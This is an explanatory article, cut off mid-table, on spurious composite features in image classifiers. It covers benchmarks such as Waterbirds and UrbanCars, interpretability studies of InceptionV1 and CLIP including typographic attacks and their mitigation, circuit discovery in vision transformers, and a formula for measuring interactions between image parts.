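# Spurious composite features in image classifiers and methods to remove them

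## What a composite feature is and what makes it spurious

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "otter", "freight car" or "snowplow". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which recognise objects by combining evidence for simpler concepts, such as wheels, windows, fur, water and road. A *concept* is a property of an image that a person can name. Some combinations of concepts are correlated with a class in the training photographs but not in the wider world. A classifier that relies on such a combination does well on images like those in its training set but fails when familiar concepts appear in a new combination, such as an otter on a lawn.

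### From pixels to class scores

A photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. The first layer computes many weighted sums over small patches of the grid and sets the negative results to zero. The next layer does much the same with the first layer's outputs, and this repeats, often through dozens of layers. Units in early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, and units in later layers to textures, parts and whole objects. A *feature* is a pattern in this activity that responds to some property of the image. Finally, for each class, the network multiplies every feature in the final hidden layer by a weight and adds up the products. The total is the class's raw score, called its *logit*. A standard formula then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one.

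Training sets a classifier's weights by taking a batch of labelled images, computing a loss that is large when the correct class gets a low probability, and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) states the goal of ordinary training as the lowest average loss over the training set, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). ERM does not distinguish a bird's webbed feet from the lake behind the bird. If a lake appears in most images labelled "waterbird", a larger weight on a lake feature lowers the average loss, so training increases that weight. Classifiers often rely on the lake even when the bird is in plain view. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), this may be because the lake is easier to learn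 or less noisy than the bird's own features.

### Composite features and interactions

A *composite feature* is a feature, or a class score, that depends on several concepts. For example, an imaginary classifier's "snowplow" logit might be 0 for an image with neither truck parts nor snow, 1 for truck parts alone, 1 for snow alone and 5 for both. If the separate effects added up, the logit for both would be 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. The remaining 3 is the *interaction*, the part of the score that appears only when both cues are present. A score with no interaction is *additive*. An additive score can still be composite. If the logit for both cues were 2, the classifier would still depend on truck parts and on snow, with zero interaction.

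The network's last step only adds, so any interaction between concepts has to arise earlier, in the layers that set negative sums to zero. A single hidden unit can produce one. Let *t* be 1 when truck parts are present and 0 otherwise, and let *s* do the same for snow. A unit that computes max(0, *t* + *s* − 1) outputs 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. The logit *t* + *s* + 3 × max(0, *t* + *s* − 1) is then 0 with neither cue, 1 with either alone and 5 with both, as required.

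This classifier would do well on winter photographs of snowplows, but it would give a delivery truck in a snowstorm a score of 5 and a snowplow parked in a depot in July a score of 1.

### Three faults

A composite feature is *spurious* when it predicts the label in the training data but not in general. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world (waterbirds spend more time near water) from those that image sampling introduces, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on waterbird pictures. Both kinds count as spurious if the task is to classify the bird by its own characteristics. A composite can be spurious because of one of its parts, because of how the parts are combined, or because one of the parts comes from detecting something else.

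The simplest fault is an *irrelevant part*, a concept in the composite that has no bearing on the class. Graffiti in "freight car" is an example, because freight cars are often spray-painted but a clean one is still a freight car. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, looked for such parts throughout ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. For each class, they took the five final-layer features that contributed most to the logit in one network, and human annotators judged from example images and heatmaps whether each feature belonged to the object. The annotators found 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs spurious, spread over 357 classes. One was water for "otter", though water would be a valid feature for "lakeshore". The researchers then tested 89 models, and all of them did worse on images where the spurious cues were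 weak. The models also tended to have trouble with the same classes, which suggests that the data matter more here than the design of the network. Because the annotators judged features one at a time, the count would not include spurious combinations of parts that each seem relevant on their own.

That is the second fault, an *accidental combination*. Each part is harmless alone, and only the combination predicts the label, and only in the training data. Suppose that a classifier has to tell buses from trucks, and that its training images come from a town with red buses and white trucks and from a rural district with white buses and red trucks:

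| Vehicle colour | Background | Images of buses | Images of trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | City | 100 | 0 |
| White | Countryside | 100 | 0 |
| Red | Countryside | 0 | 100 |
| White | City | 0 | 100 |

Half of the red vehicles in the training set are buses, and so are half of the vehicles in the city. Neither color nor location alone predicts the label, but the two together predict it perfectly. A classifier that relied on the pair would misclassify a red truck in the city as a bus.

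An additive score cannot capture the pattern in this table. If colour and background each contributed a fixed amount to the "bus" score, the first two rows' scores would add up to the same total as the last two rows' scores, so the first two could not both be high while the last two were both low. A classifier therefore needs an interaction between features to use an accidental combination in this pure form, though it can use an irrelevant part without one.

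*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives an example of the same problem in text. The training phrases are "very good" and "not bad", both positive, and "very bad" and "not good", both negative. Every word occurs equally often with each label, yet a model that memorises the word pairs gets all four phrases right and then gets "not very good" wrong, because it contains "very good". Schwartz and Stanovsky also warn that adding examples until every pair is balanced would remove any rule that depends on a pair, including a correct one. This would do no harm in the bus example, where the shape of the vehicle would still predict the label, but it would remove the signal needed to learn a class that is defined by a combination of attributes. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing which attributes are irrelevant to the class, which can't be determined from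 the counts alone.

How readily a network learns an accidental pair is less clear. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a two-layer network where the correct label depends on a pair of inputs, in the same pattern as the table, and a third input, the cue, agrees with the label most of the time. They proved that the network learns the cue first, exponentially fast, and that this hinders it from learning the pair. When exceptions to the cue are rare enough, accuracy tends to 100% on examples that follow the cue and to 0% on those that do not, even with roughly enough data to learn the pair if the cue were absent. For a milder correlation, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the pair while retaining the cue. In their theorem the pair is genuine and the cue is spurious, but the same mechanism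 should also hinder the learning of spurious pairs. If so, accidental combinations are mainly a risk where no single concept predicts the label nearly as well.

The third fault is a *borrowed detector*, a feature that detects one object and also serves as a part of another. Sharing features is normal and useful, and a wheel detector can serve both cars and bicycles. It becomes a fault when the shared feature responds to something that the second object does not contain. Wang and colleagues found a feature that responds to flowers and contributes to both "daisy" and "monarch butterfly". Butterflies tend to sit on flowers but do not contain them, so the feature is also an irrelevant part for that class. Deleting it to improve the butterfly score will damage the daisy score, because the daisy is itself a flower.

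### Missing and rare combinations

All three arise from gaps in the data. If nearly every monarch in the training set sits on a flower, the few that aren't on one contribute little to the average loss, and the model can easily lower that loss by reusing a flower feature it already has for daisies. In the table of buses and trucks, the gaps are the zeros, and adding a hundred red trucks in the city would be enough to stop the rule from working.

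Large datasets have such gaps too. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) charted which nouns and adjectives occur together in LAION-400M, a huge set of captioned web images, and most cells were empty. They then trained networks from scratch on simple images with two labelled concepts, such as a digit's colour and identity, and withheld some of the pairings. When each concept had three values and the training set included two of the three pairings for each value, accuracy was close to 100% on the pairings in the training set, but digit recognition fell by about 78% on the withheld ones.

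Adding more images of the same pairings hardly helped. With only one pairing per value, four times as many images still left accuracy drops of 60 to 80%, because each shape then comes in a single colour and extra images contain nothing that could separate the two. Adding new pairings did help, and once the training set covered over three quarters of the possible pairings, accuracy on the rest passed 90% on most of the datasets. By then the features had also become largely additive, meaning that the activity for a red square was close to a "red" pattern plus a "square" pattern.

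Low training loss does not show that a network treats the parts of a combination separately. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) points out that when combinations are missing from the training data, models that treat the parts separately and models that do not can fit that data equally well. Something else, such as the architecture, extra data or pretraining, has to favour the models that separate the parts.

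Some evidence suggests that missing combinations are less of an obstacle at scale. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tests how well CLIP, a model that learns from images and their captions, finds the image for a given text. In 17 to 44% of the test samples, known concepts appeared in combinations that were absent from the pretraining data. Performance on these samples still rose steadily with the frequency of the individual objects, so rare objects, not missing pairs, seemed to limit performance. The study concerns objects that appear side by side, whereas Uselis and colleagues varied the attributes of a single object, which may explain part of the difference in results.

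### Three test sets and worst-group accuracy

To measure these failures, researchers use datasets with a known irrelevant attribute. They divide the images into *groups*, one for each combination of label and attribute value, and report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst.

The best-known example is the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of one photo collection and pasted them onto land or water backgrounds from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each class has the matching background, so a rule that used only the background would be correct on 95% of training images. The test set splits each class evenly between land and water backgrounds. Some of the original labels are wrong, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally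 Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also reports results on a corrected version. The group sizes in the table below come from *Mind the GAP* (2024), and the numbers of correct answers are illustrative.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 | 2,232 | 99.0% |
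| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 | 1,804 | 80.0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 | 385 | 60.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 | 610 | 95.0% |

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest figure in the last column, 60.0%. The classifier gets 5,031 of the 5,794 test images right, or 86.8%. Papers on Waterbirds usually report a different average, which weights each group by its share of the training set. Here that average is 96.9%, and the worst group barely affects it because that group makes up so little of the training set.

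Real results are similar. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues got an average accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. Accuracy on the training images was at least 99.9% in every group, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so the network had apparently memorised those birds without learning anything that carried over to new ones. Worst-group accuracy depends heavily on how the network is trained. In the same paper, ordinary training reached only 21.3% with a much stronger penalty on large weights, and 6.7% after a single pass through the data. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reports 74.1%. Because the figure varies this much, comparisons between methods are safe only within one study.

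CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs, and the usual task is to tell blond hair from darker hair, with gender as the irrelevant attribute. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In the training set, 98% of the men are not blond, while many women are blond and many are not. With ordinary training, Sagawa and colleagues got 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% in the worst group. The test set has only 180 blond men, so a single image shifts that group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. In *ViG-Bias*, Marani, Hanini and colleagues (2024) made heatmaps of the regions that most influenced such a classifier. On images that break the correlation, the highlighted regions overlapped more with the face than with the hair.

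Waterbirds and CelebA each have one irrelevant attribute, so they mostly test for irrelevant parts, while UrbanCars has two. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues made the UrbanCars images by pasting a car and a second object onto a street or country scene. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from "country" ones, such as trucks and vans. The background (such as an alley or a forest road) and the second object (such as a fire hydrant or a cow) each match the label 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both match in 90.25% of the training images, only the background matches in 4.75%, only the object matches in another 4.75%, and neither matches in 0.25%. Car, background and object have two values each, which gives eight groups. These are equally common in the test set, which has 1,000 images according to *Inference Dynamics* (2026).

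In Li and colleagues' experiments, a network trained in the ordinary way reached 97.6% accuracy on the training mixture. Accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background was misleading, by 11.2 when only the object was, and by 69.2 when both were. The last drop is far more than the sum of the other two, which suggests but does not establish that the network has an interaction between background and object.

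The conclusion does not follow, because a purely additive score can produce the same pattern. Suppose the car itself contributes 3 points to the correct label's lead over the wrong one, and each cue adds 2 when it matches and subtracts 2 when it does not. The lead is 7 with both cues matching, 3 with one and −1 with neither, so accuracy collapses only when both cues mislead. Alavi derived a rule of this kind for a simple linear model and tested it on networks that told cats from dogs in images with four artificial cues. The effects of changing one cue at a time predicted accuracy when several were changed at once, with an R² of 0.996.

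In UrbanCars, the background and object cues are independent within each class. A matching background or a matching object each multiplies the odds of a label by 19 (0.95 to 0.05), so both together multiply them by 19 × 19. On the logarithmic scale of logits, each cue adds about 2.9, and the pair adds nothing extra. The best way to use the two cues is therefore to add their contributions, and the dataset contains no accidental combination for a network to learn. A network might still develop an interaction between the cues, but this could only be detected from its logits.

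## How classifiers build objects out of parts

Test sets such as Waterbirds can show that a classifier depends on the wrong cue, but not where the network combines that cue with others. To find out, researchers have to examine the network's features and weights. Much of the early work of this kind used InceptionV1, which won the classification task of the 2014 ImageNet competition.

### Cars and dogs in InceptionV1

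In a network like InceptionV1, each neuron applies the same weights to every patch of the layer below. An earlier neuron therefore connects to a later one through a small grid of weights, for example 5 by 5, with one weight for each position in the patch. A positive weight raises the later neuron's activity when the earlier neuron's feature appears at that position, and a negative weight lowers it.

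In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) read a classifier's weights directly and found a neuron that detects cars, somewhat past the middle of the network. It combines features from the previous layers that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. Windows activate it at the top of the image patch and wheels at the bottom, so it depends on the arrangement of the parts as well as their presence. A row of wheels above a row of windows should activate it less than a car does.

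Since negative totals become zero, a neuron acts roughly like a logical AND if no single part can lift its total above zero, and roughly like an OR if any part can. Olah and colleagues report finding circuits (sets of connected features) that implement AND, OR and XOR (one or the other but not both) on high-level visual features.

Olah and colleagues describe a dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 that comes close to an XOR. Over three layers, the network has one pathway for dog heads that face left and a mirrored one for heads that face right, and each pathway inhibits the other. Neurons in the next layer then respond to either direction. The circuit is also sensitive to how parts are arranged. Its "head with neck" neurons, for instance, respond only when the head is on the correct side of the neck. A network that simply added up eyes, fur and snout wherever they appeared would score a scrambled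 dog as highly as a real one. However, Olah and colleagues also note more direct connections, through which parts of a head influence the later detectors without passing through the left and right pathways. A jumble of dog parts can therefore still add to those detectors' activation.

In the layer after the car detector, the car feature is spread over several neurons that mostly detect other things, especially dogs. Olah and colleagues call this *superposition* and suggest that it saves neurons. A later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together in the data, so an image of a dog in front of a car could cause errors.

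Superposition also makes a network harder to interpret. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have no visible property in common. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called *polysemantic*. If two connected neurons each have five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between concepts.

The best-supported reading in *Zoom In* is of a much simpler feature, the curve detector. The team tested it with synthetic curves and rotated images. They also set all the weights by hand, following their own account of the algorithm, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. They had no comparable test for the car detector, and they left editing the weights of the dog-head circuit to later work. Still, such readings are easy to refute in principle, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able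 to predict what happens when a weight changes.

### Windows, a crane and water

Reading weights one at a time is slow and does not show which combinations of neurons the network uses. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues had earlier tried to map a whole layer at once in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019). They ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded the activity of all neurons in a layer at one random position in each photograph. An algorithm then arranged the million records on a flat map, with similar ones close together. The researchers laid a grid over the map, averaged the records in each cell, and generated a picture that would produce roughly that average activity. The result is a grid of pictures showing what the layer can represent, with regions for fur, plants, fruit, text and water.

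The paper also estimates how much each cell's activity adds to the logit of a given class. The estimate is the sum, over all neurons, of each neuron's activity times the rate at which the logit rises when that neuron becomes slightly more active. For the class "fireboat" and a layer well before the last, three main clusters stood out, which the paper sums up as "Windows + crane + water = 'fireboat'".

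The windows in this sum support "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat". At this stage, the setting largely separates the two classes, since fireboats appear on water and streetcars among buildings. The classifier therefore relies heavily on water to recognize a fireboat, even though a fireboat can also be in dry dock. In a middle layer, patches of plain water also support the animal classes "starfish", "stingray" and "hippopotamus" with no animal in view, and the water activity that supports "seashore" also supports "sea lion".

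Contributions add up exactly in the last layer before the logits, but in earlier layers the estimate is only a linear approximation and can hide an interaction. For example, the imaginary snowplow logit from the previous section is 5 when truck parts and snow are both present. Near that point, a small increase in either cue raises the logit at a rate of 4. The method would therefore assign each cue 4 points, for a total of 8, and neither figure would show that 3 of the 5 points depend on having both cues. So "windows + crane + water" lists the parts without showing whether the network adds them or requires them together.

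Some parts do merge between layers. Sand and water are separate clusters in a middle layer, and both support "sandbar". By the last layer, a single cluster contains both. But a map like this can only show combinations that occur in the photographs. Carter and colleagues list this among its limits, explaining that averaging discards how neurons combine, so the atlas gives little help in thinking about new combinations. Spurious composite features fail on those new combinations.

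### Pasting parts into photographs

The atlas did suggest some experiments. To compare two similar classes, Carter and colleagues plotted the clusters by which class they favoured. For "snorkel" against "scuba diver", one cluster on the scuba side showed something round, shiny and metallic, and also strongly supported "steam locomotive". The network seemed to be using its locomotive detector to recognise a diver's air tank, an example of what the previous section calls a borrowed detector. The team added a picture resembling the metallic shape to a photograph labelled "snorkel" to see whether the scores would move towards "scuba diver".

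The classes "grey whale" and "great white shark" overlap in a similar way. One detector that supports "great white shark" responded to white teeth and a pink mouth, and also to the red stitching on a white baseball. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the top prediction to "great white shark", and enlarging the ball changed it to "baseball". The snorkel results followed much the same pattern. Size matters here because the detector supports both "great white shark" and "baseball". A small ball adds enough evidence to change the prediction from whale to shark, while a large one also provides plenty of evidence for "baseball".

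Their last example compared "frying pan" with "wok". Noodles counted towards "wok", so the team pasted noodles into a picture of a frying pan. As they expected, this patch was less effective at lowering the "frying pan" score, since noodles lay closer to the middle of the plot. The cause is probably different too, because noodles don't resemble a wok in the way that a baseball resembles a shark's mouth. The team suspects that the training set had more woks with noodles than frying pans with noodles, which would make noodles an irrelevant part.

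Carter and colleagues tested ten patches on 1,000 training images of the relevant class. The patches changed the prediction to the intended class in about 40% of images, and in about half when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each image. The researchers also compared every patch with one made of random noise. This control is needed because a patch covers part of the photograph, and hiding a whale's head might be enough to make the classifier predict a shark, even without a baseball. Noise is quite unlike an ordinary object, so pasting in a teapot would have been a stricter test of whether the baseball's stitching mattered.

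The paper reports several limits. The examples were picked by hand, many pairs of classes yield no such patch, some pictures in the atlas have no effect when pasted, and only one network was tested. Patches that a computer optimises to fool a network work far more reliably. The hand-made patches are interesting because people predicted them from an account of how the network combines parts, and the predictions came true fairly often. The success rate was 2 in 5, so most photographs kept enough other evidence to prevent the misclassification.

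### Matching neurons to logical formulas

With the atlas, a person had to look at a picture and decide what it showed. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, automated this step by searching for a logical formula, built from concepts, that describes when a neuron is active. They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained on the Places365 dataset to recognise scenes such as "corridor" or "swimming hole". The 1,105 concepts came from a collection of images in which people had labelled every pixel with scenes, objects, parts and colours.

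The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the images through the network and stretch each neuron's activity map to the size of the image, so that every pixel has an activity value.
2. Mark the 0.5% of all pixels where the neuron is most active. This turns its activity into a yes-or-no mask.
3. Compare the mask with each concept's pixels. The score is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them, called intersection over union (IoU). It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap.
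4. Keep the ten best formulas, extend each with another concept by means of AND, OR or NOT, score the results, and again keep the ten best. Repeat up to a maximum length.

One formula the search found is *(water OR river) AND NOT blue*. The pixel counts below are invented to show how a search could arrive at it. Suppose the neuron's mask has 100 pixels. Of these, 65 show water (5 of them blue), 20 show a river that is not blue, and 15 show something else. The whole collection has 300 water pixels, 180 of them blue, and 60 river pixels, 20 of them blue.

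| Formula | Pixels that fit | Also in the neuron's mask | In at least one set | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 300 | 65 | 335 | 0.19 |
| water OR river | 360 | 85 | 375 | 0.23 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 160 | 80 | 180 | 0.44 |

Adding "river" captures 20 more of the pixels where the neuron is active, but also 40 where it is not. Excluding blue then removes 195 pixels that don't match and only 5 that do, which nearly doubles the score.

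Real scores were much lower, with an average IoU of 0.059 for single concepts and 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. This is partly because the mask always covers 0.5% of the pixels, so a neuron that picks out only the clearest examples of a concept covering 5% of the pixels cannot score above 0.1. Mu and Andreas also mention noisy activity and unlabelled concepts. Longer formulas have more freedom to fit, so a rising score alone is weak evidence that a neuron follows the formula. But the longer formulas did describe particular neurons better. Neuron 106 responds to sports grounds in general, yet its best single-concept label was "bullring", at an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula lists pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and the like, excludes football fields and railings, and scores 0.17.

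Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% were polysemantic, responding to at least some unrelated things. Some of the meaningful combinations join concepts that are unrelated in language but look alike. For example, *cradle OR autobus OR fire escape* describes a neuron that responds to vertical rails, for which the collection had no label.

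Mu and Andreas's formulas apply to one pixel at a time, so they cannot express a composite feature like the car detector's, with windows above and wheels below. Mu and Andreas left relations such as "above" and "below" to future work. Because a pixel seldom belongs to two separate objects, AND mostly joins an object to a scene or a colour, as in *living room AND (sofa OR cushion)*. Most of the formulas are lists of alternatives joined by OR, which may be due as much to the method as to the network.

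The neurons feed directly into the class scores, so the weight between a neuron and a class shows how much the neuron contributes. Many strong connections made sense, such as foliage and water for "swimming hole". Others looked suspicious, and Mu and Andreas tested several by altering photographs. They ran some of the altered images through four networks trained on Places365: ResNet-18 itself, AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161.

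One of the main contributors to "swimming hole" is a neuron that responds to water that is not blue. Recolouring the water blue changed the prediction to "grotto" in many of the networks. Another neuron, which contributes to "clean room", also responds to ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed ResNet-18's prediction to "clean room", but this did not happen across the other networks. The researchers infer that the water-colour effect reflects a bias in the shared training data, whereas the igloo effect is specific to one network. This is reasonable, but four networks is a small sample, and a common bias could also come from similarities in how the networks process images.

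In a third test, based on the rail detector, pasting a cradle into a picture of a street could change the prediction to "fire escape". This worked less reliably than the igloo test when the team varied the size and position of the pasted object. If the object was too small, the prediction usually did not change.

A neuron that is easy to describe is not always reliable. Among the scene-recognition neurons, the ones with better-fitting formulas tended to be active on images that the network classified correctly (a correlation of 0.31). Mu and Andreas also studied a network that predicts whether one sentence follows from another, where the correlation was −0.60. In that task, a rule short enough to fit a formula is usually too simple to be right. For example, one neuron responded to the word "nobody" and pushed the prediction towards "contradiction". Given the premise that three women prepare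 a meal in a kitchen, the network wrongly classified "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" as a contradiction.

Mu and Andreas warn against taking a formula as causal proof that the network encodes a concept. They also point out that a network may encode a concept even when no formula contains it, because the collection may lack the label or the network may spread the concept over several neurons, as InceptionV1 does with cars.

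### Piggy banks and dollar signs

Scene and object classifiers of this period learned from fixed lists of labels. CLIP, which learns from captions, combines more abstract parts. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found CLIP neurons that respond to a subject in photographs, drawings and written words. A Spider-Man neuron, for example, responds to the costumed hero, to spiders and to an image of the word "spider". The team classified 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer and could interpret 76% of them. Another 18% were polysemantic, and they could not interpret the remaining 6%.

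To see how such neurons combine into object classes, the OpenAI researchers used a *sparse linear probe*, a simple classifier that computes each class's logit as a weighted sum of CLIP's neurons. Training pushes most of the weights to zero, so a person can see which few neurons contribute to each class. One of the neurons for "piggy bank" is a finance neuron, which responds to pictures of piggy banks but also, according to the researchers, to the string "$$$". Adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog made the model classify the dog as a piggy bank.

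A weighted sum shows how this can happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the "piggy bank" logit is 2 × finance + 1 × toys. A photograph of a poodle gives a "poodle" logit of 5, a finance activity of 0 and a toy activity of 0.5, so the "piggy bank" logit is 0.5. If the dollar signs raise the finance activity to 3, the "piggy bank" logit rises to 6.5 and exceeds the "poodle" logit. This failure is particular to additive composites. The sum doesn't require the parts to occur together, so enough of one part makes up for the absence of the rest. An interaction would help here, since the dollar signs would add nothing if finance counted only in the presence of something shaped like a pig.

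Associating piggy banks with finance is reasonable, but the neuron responds too broadly, so written words can mislead the model. Goh and colleagues overlaid the word "iPod" eight times on a photograph of a meerkat, and the model gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. A handwritten note is often enough. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes an apple being classified as an "iPod" because of a note with that word on it. Such tricks are called *typographic attacks*.

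Some concepts in CLIP have no neuron of their own. The model often recognises photographs of San Francisco, but OpenAI's researchers found no San Francisco neuron and could not break the concept down neatly into others such as "California" and "city". They suspect the information lies in a pattern across many neurons.

The dollar-sign test came from people studying one neuron at a time. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, found such weak points automatically in a version of CLIP built as a *vision transformer*, which cuts the image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. Attention heads carry information between patches, and MLP blocks, which contain the neurons, process each patch separately. Every attention head and MLP block adds its output to a running total, the *residual stream*, which later components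 take as input.

Gandelsman and colleagues calculated what each neuron in CLIP contributes to the final output through the later attention heads. Each neuron mattered for fewer than 2% of images, and its effect was close to a single direction in the space that CLIP uses for both images and text, so they could describe the effect with a short weighted list of phrases. One neuron's list includes a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a bullmastiff. When the phrases came from a different pool of words, its list included "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet". If two unrelated concepts share neurons, adding one to an image may push the prediction towards the other. The team used such overlaps to mass-produce images containing concepts that CLIP wrongly associates with another class, and these images fooled CLIP at a significant rate.

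Their work also exposes a problem with ablation, the standard way to test what a neuron does. When they replaced the activity of all neurons in one late layer with average values, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell to 52.3%. When they averaged out only the neurons' contributions that pass through the attention heads, it fell to 29.6%. The larger intervention did less damage because later layers could partly compensate for the changed input, an effect called self-repair. An experimenter who switches off a spurious feature and sees little change may therefore underestimate how much the network normally uses it.

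### Circuits in vision transformers

*Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) uses automatic search to find circuits in vision transformers. It looks for the connections between components, whereas earlier circuit studies of vision models mostly listed the neurons or features that matter for a prediction. Each attention head and MLP block is a node, and each path from one node's output to another's input is an edge. A circuit is a subset of the edges, and it is *faithful* if the network performs nearly as well when only those edges carry information about the object.

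Their method compares two versions of each photograph. The clean version shows, say, a zebra. In the corrupted version, software has cut out the zebra and filled the hole with plausible background. The network processes both, and the researchers then rebuild the input to each component as

input = sum of clean outputs over kept edges + sum of corrupted outputs over dropped edges.

The search goes through the edges one by one. If switching an edge from clean to corrupted barely changes the zebra logit, the search permanently removes it. The surviving circuit is then tested on classification accuracy rather than the logit change used in the search.

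In ViT-B, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the circuits kept fewer than 10% of the edges and still gave near-perfect accuracy on the target class. The best competing method needed roughly ten times as many edges for similar accuracy. Small circuits also worked well in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

These impressive figures come only from images of the target class, so a zebra circuit that also produced "zebra" for horses would score just as well. Żukowska and colleagues offer some evidence against this possibility. When they merged the circuits of two classes, the merged circuit distinguished the two classes without further training.

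A second limitation is that the search can miss spurious features in the background. Both versions of a photograph have the same background, so an edge that carries only background information has nearly the same value in each. The search drops this edge because swapping one value for the other changes almost nothing. The dropped edge still passes background information to the rest of the network, using its value from the corrupted run. The paper presents this as an advantage because it steers the search towards the object. But it also means that a faithful "fireboat" circuit could omit water even if the full network depends heavily on it, and that the small circuit still relies on edges outside it. Graffiti on a freight car could enter the circuit because it disappears along with the car in the corrupted version.

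The search also does not return the same circuit every time. The team ran it 20 times per class, each time on a different sample of 128 images, and measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in either. The overlap was typically 0.6 to 0.8, which means that two circuits of 100 edges each would share 75 to 89 edges. Edges that start at attention heads varied the most, and larger samples gave more consistent results. Żukowska and colleagues interpret the variation as real redundancy, in which several overlapping sets of edges can perform the same function. They acknowledge that chance also plays a part, because an early choice between two similar edges affects later choices. Either way, an edge's absence from one circuit is poor evidence that the network does not use it. According to their survey of related work, another 2026 study,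 *Certified Circuits*, addresses this instability for circuits made of neurons by guaranteeing that a neuron's membership in a circuit will not change under limited edits to the dataset.

Similar classes tend to share edges. The circuits for two breeds of corgi overlap far more than either does with the circuit for "revolver". The revolver circuit overlaps most with those for rifles. This is the normal sharing of parts on a larger scale, and it suggests that intervening on one class's circuit will often affect similar classes.

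Żukowska and colleagues also applied the method to typographic attacks. They compared photographs with and without overlaid text, found circuits for 13 effective attack words, and measured the average difference that the text made to each component in the circuit. They then subtracted activity in the direction of that difference while the network processed new images. The table gives averages for OpenCLIP.

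| Overlaid text | Attack success before | Attack success after | Accuracy on clean images before | Accuracy on clean images after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% | 2.8% | 57.0% | 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% | 1.6% | 57.1% | 55.7% |
| Words along the border | 39.5% | 3.1% | 57.1% | 49.9% |

The researchers chose the strength of the subtraction so that attacks would succeed about 90% less often, so a drop of that size is expected. The losses on clean images are more informative. They are small in the first two rows and about seven points in the third. The same treatment reduced attack success much less reliably when applied to random edges. With edges from outside the circuit, strong subtraction up to the middle layers sometimes made the attacks more successful.

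The result of a second application was less clear. One test uses captions into which words for weapons and other dangers have been inserted. The unmodified model matched images to these altered captions 11.7% of the time. Subtracting along the circuits for "rifle", "assault rifle" and "revolver" reduced this to about 5%, but subtracting along random sets of edges of the same size reduced it to about 9%. Roughly two fifths of the improvement therefore did not depend on finding the right circuit.

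## Measuring and training the interactions between parts

Researchers can hide parts of an image to test whether a classifier adds up the parts of "fireboat" or needs them together. They can record the class score for every possible selection of visible parts, then calculate how much of the score depends on a particular combination. Most of this work comes from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

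### The AND interaction

Let *v*(*T*) be the class score when only the parts in the set *T* are visible. The *AND interaction* of a set of parts *S* is

*I*(*S*) = Σ over all *T* ⊆ *S* of (−1)^(|*S*| − |*T*|) × *v*(*T*),

where |*S*| is the number of parts in *S*. The formula takes the score with all the parts visible, subtracts the scores with one part hidden, adds back those with two hidden, and so on. The remainder is the portion of the score that appears only when every part in *S* is visible. For two parts, it is *v*(*ab*) − *v*(*a*) − *v*(*b*) + *v*(∅), which gives the 3 points of interaction in the earlier snowplow example.

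Now suppose that an imaginary "snowplow" score depends on three parts: a truck cab (*a*), a blade (*b*) and snow (*c*).

| Visible parts | Score *v* | Interaction *I* |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| *a* | 1 | 1 |
| *b* | 1 | 1 |
| *c* | 0 | 0 |
| *a*, *b* | 2 | 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 |
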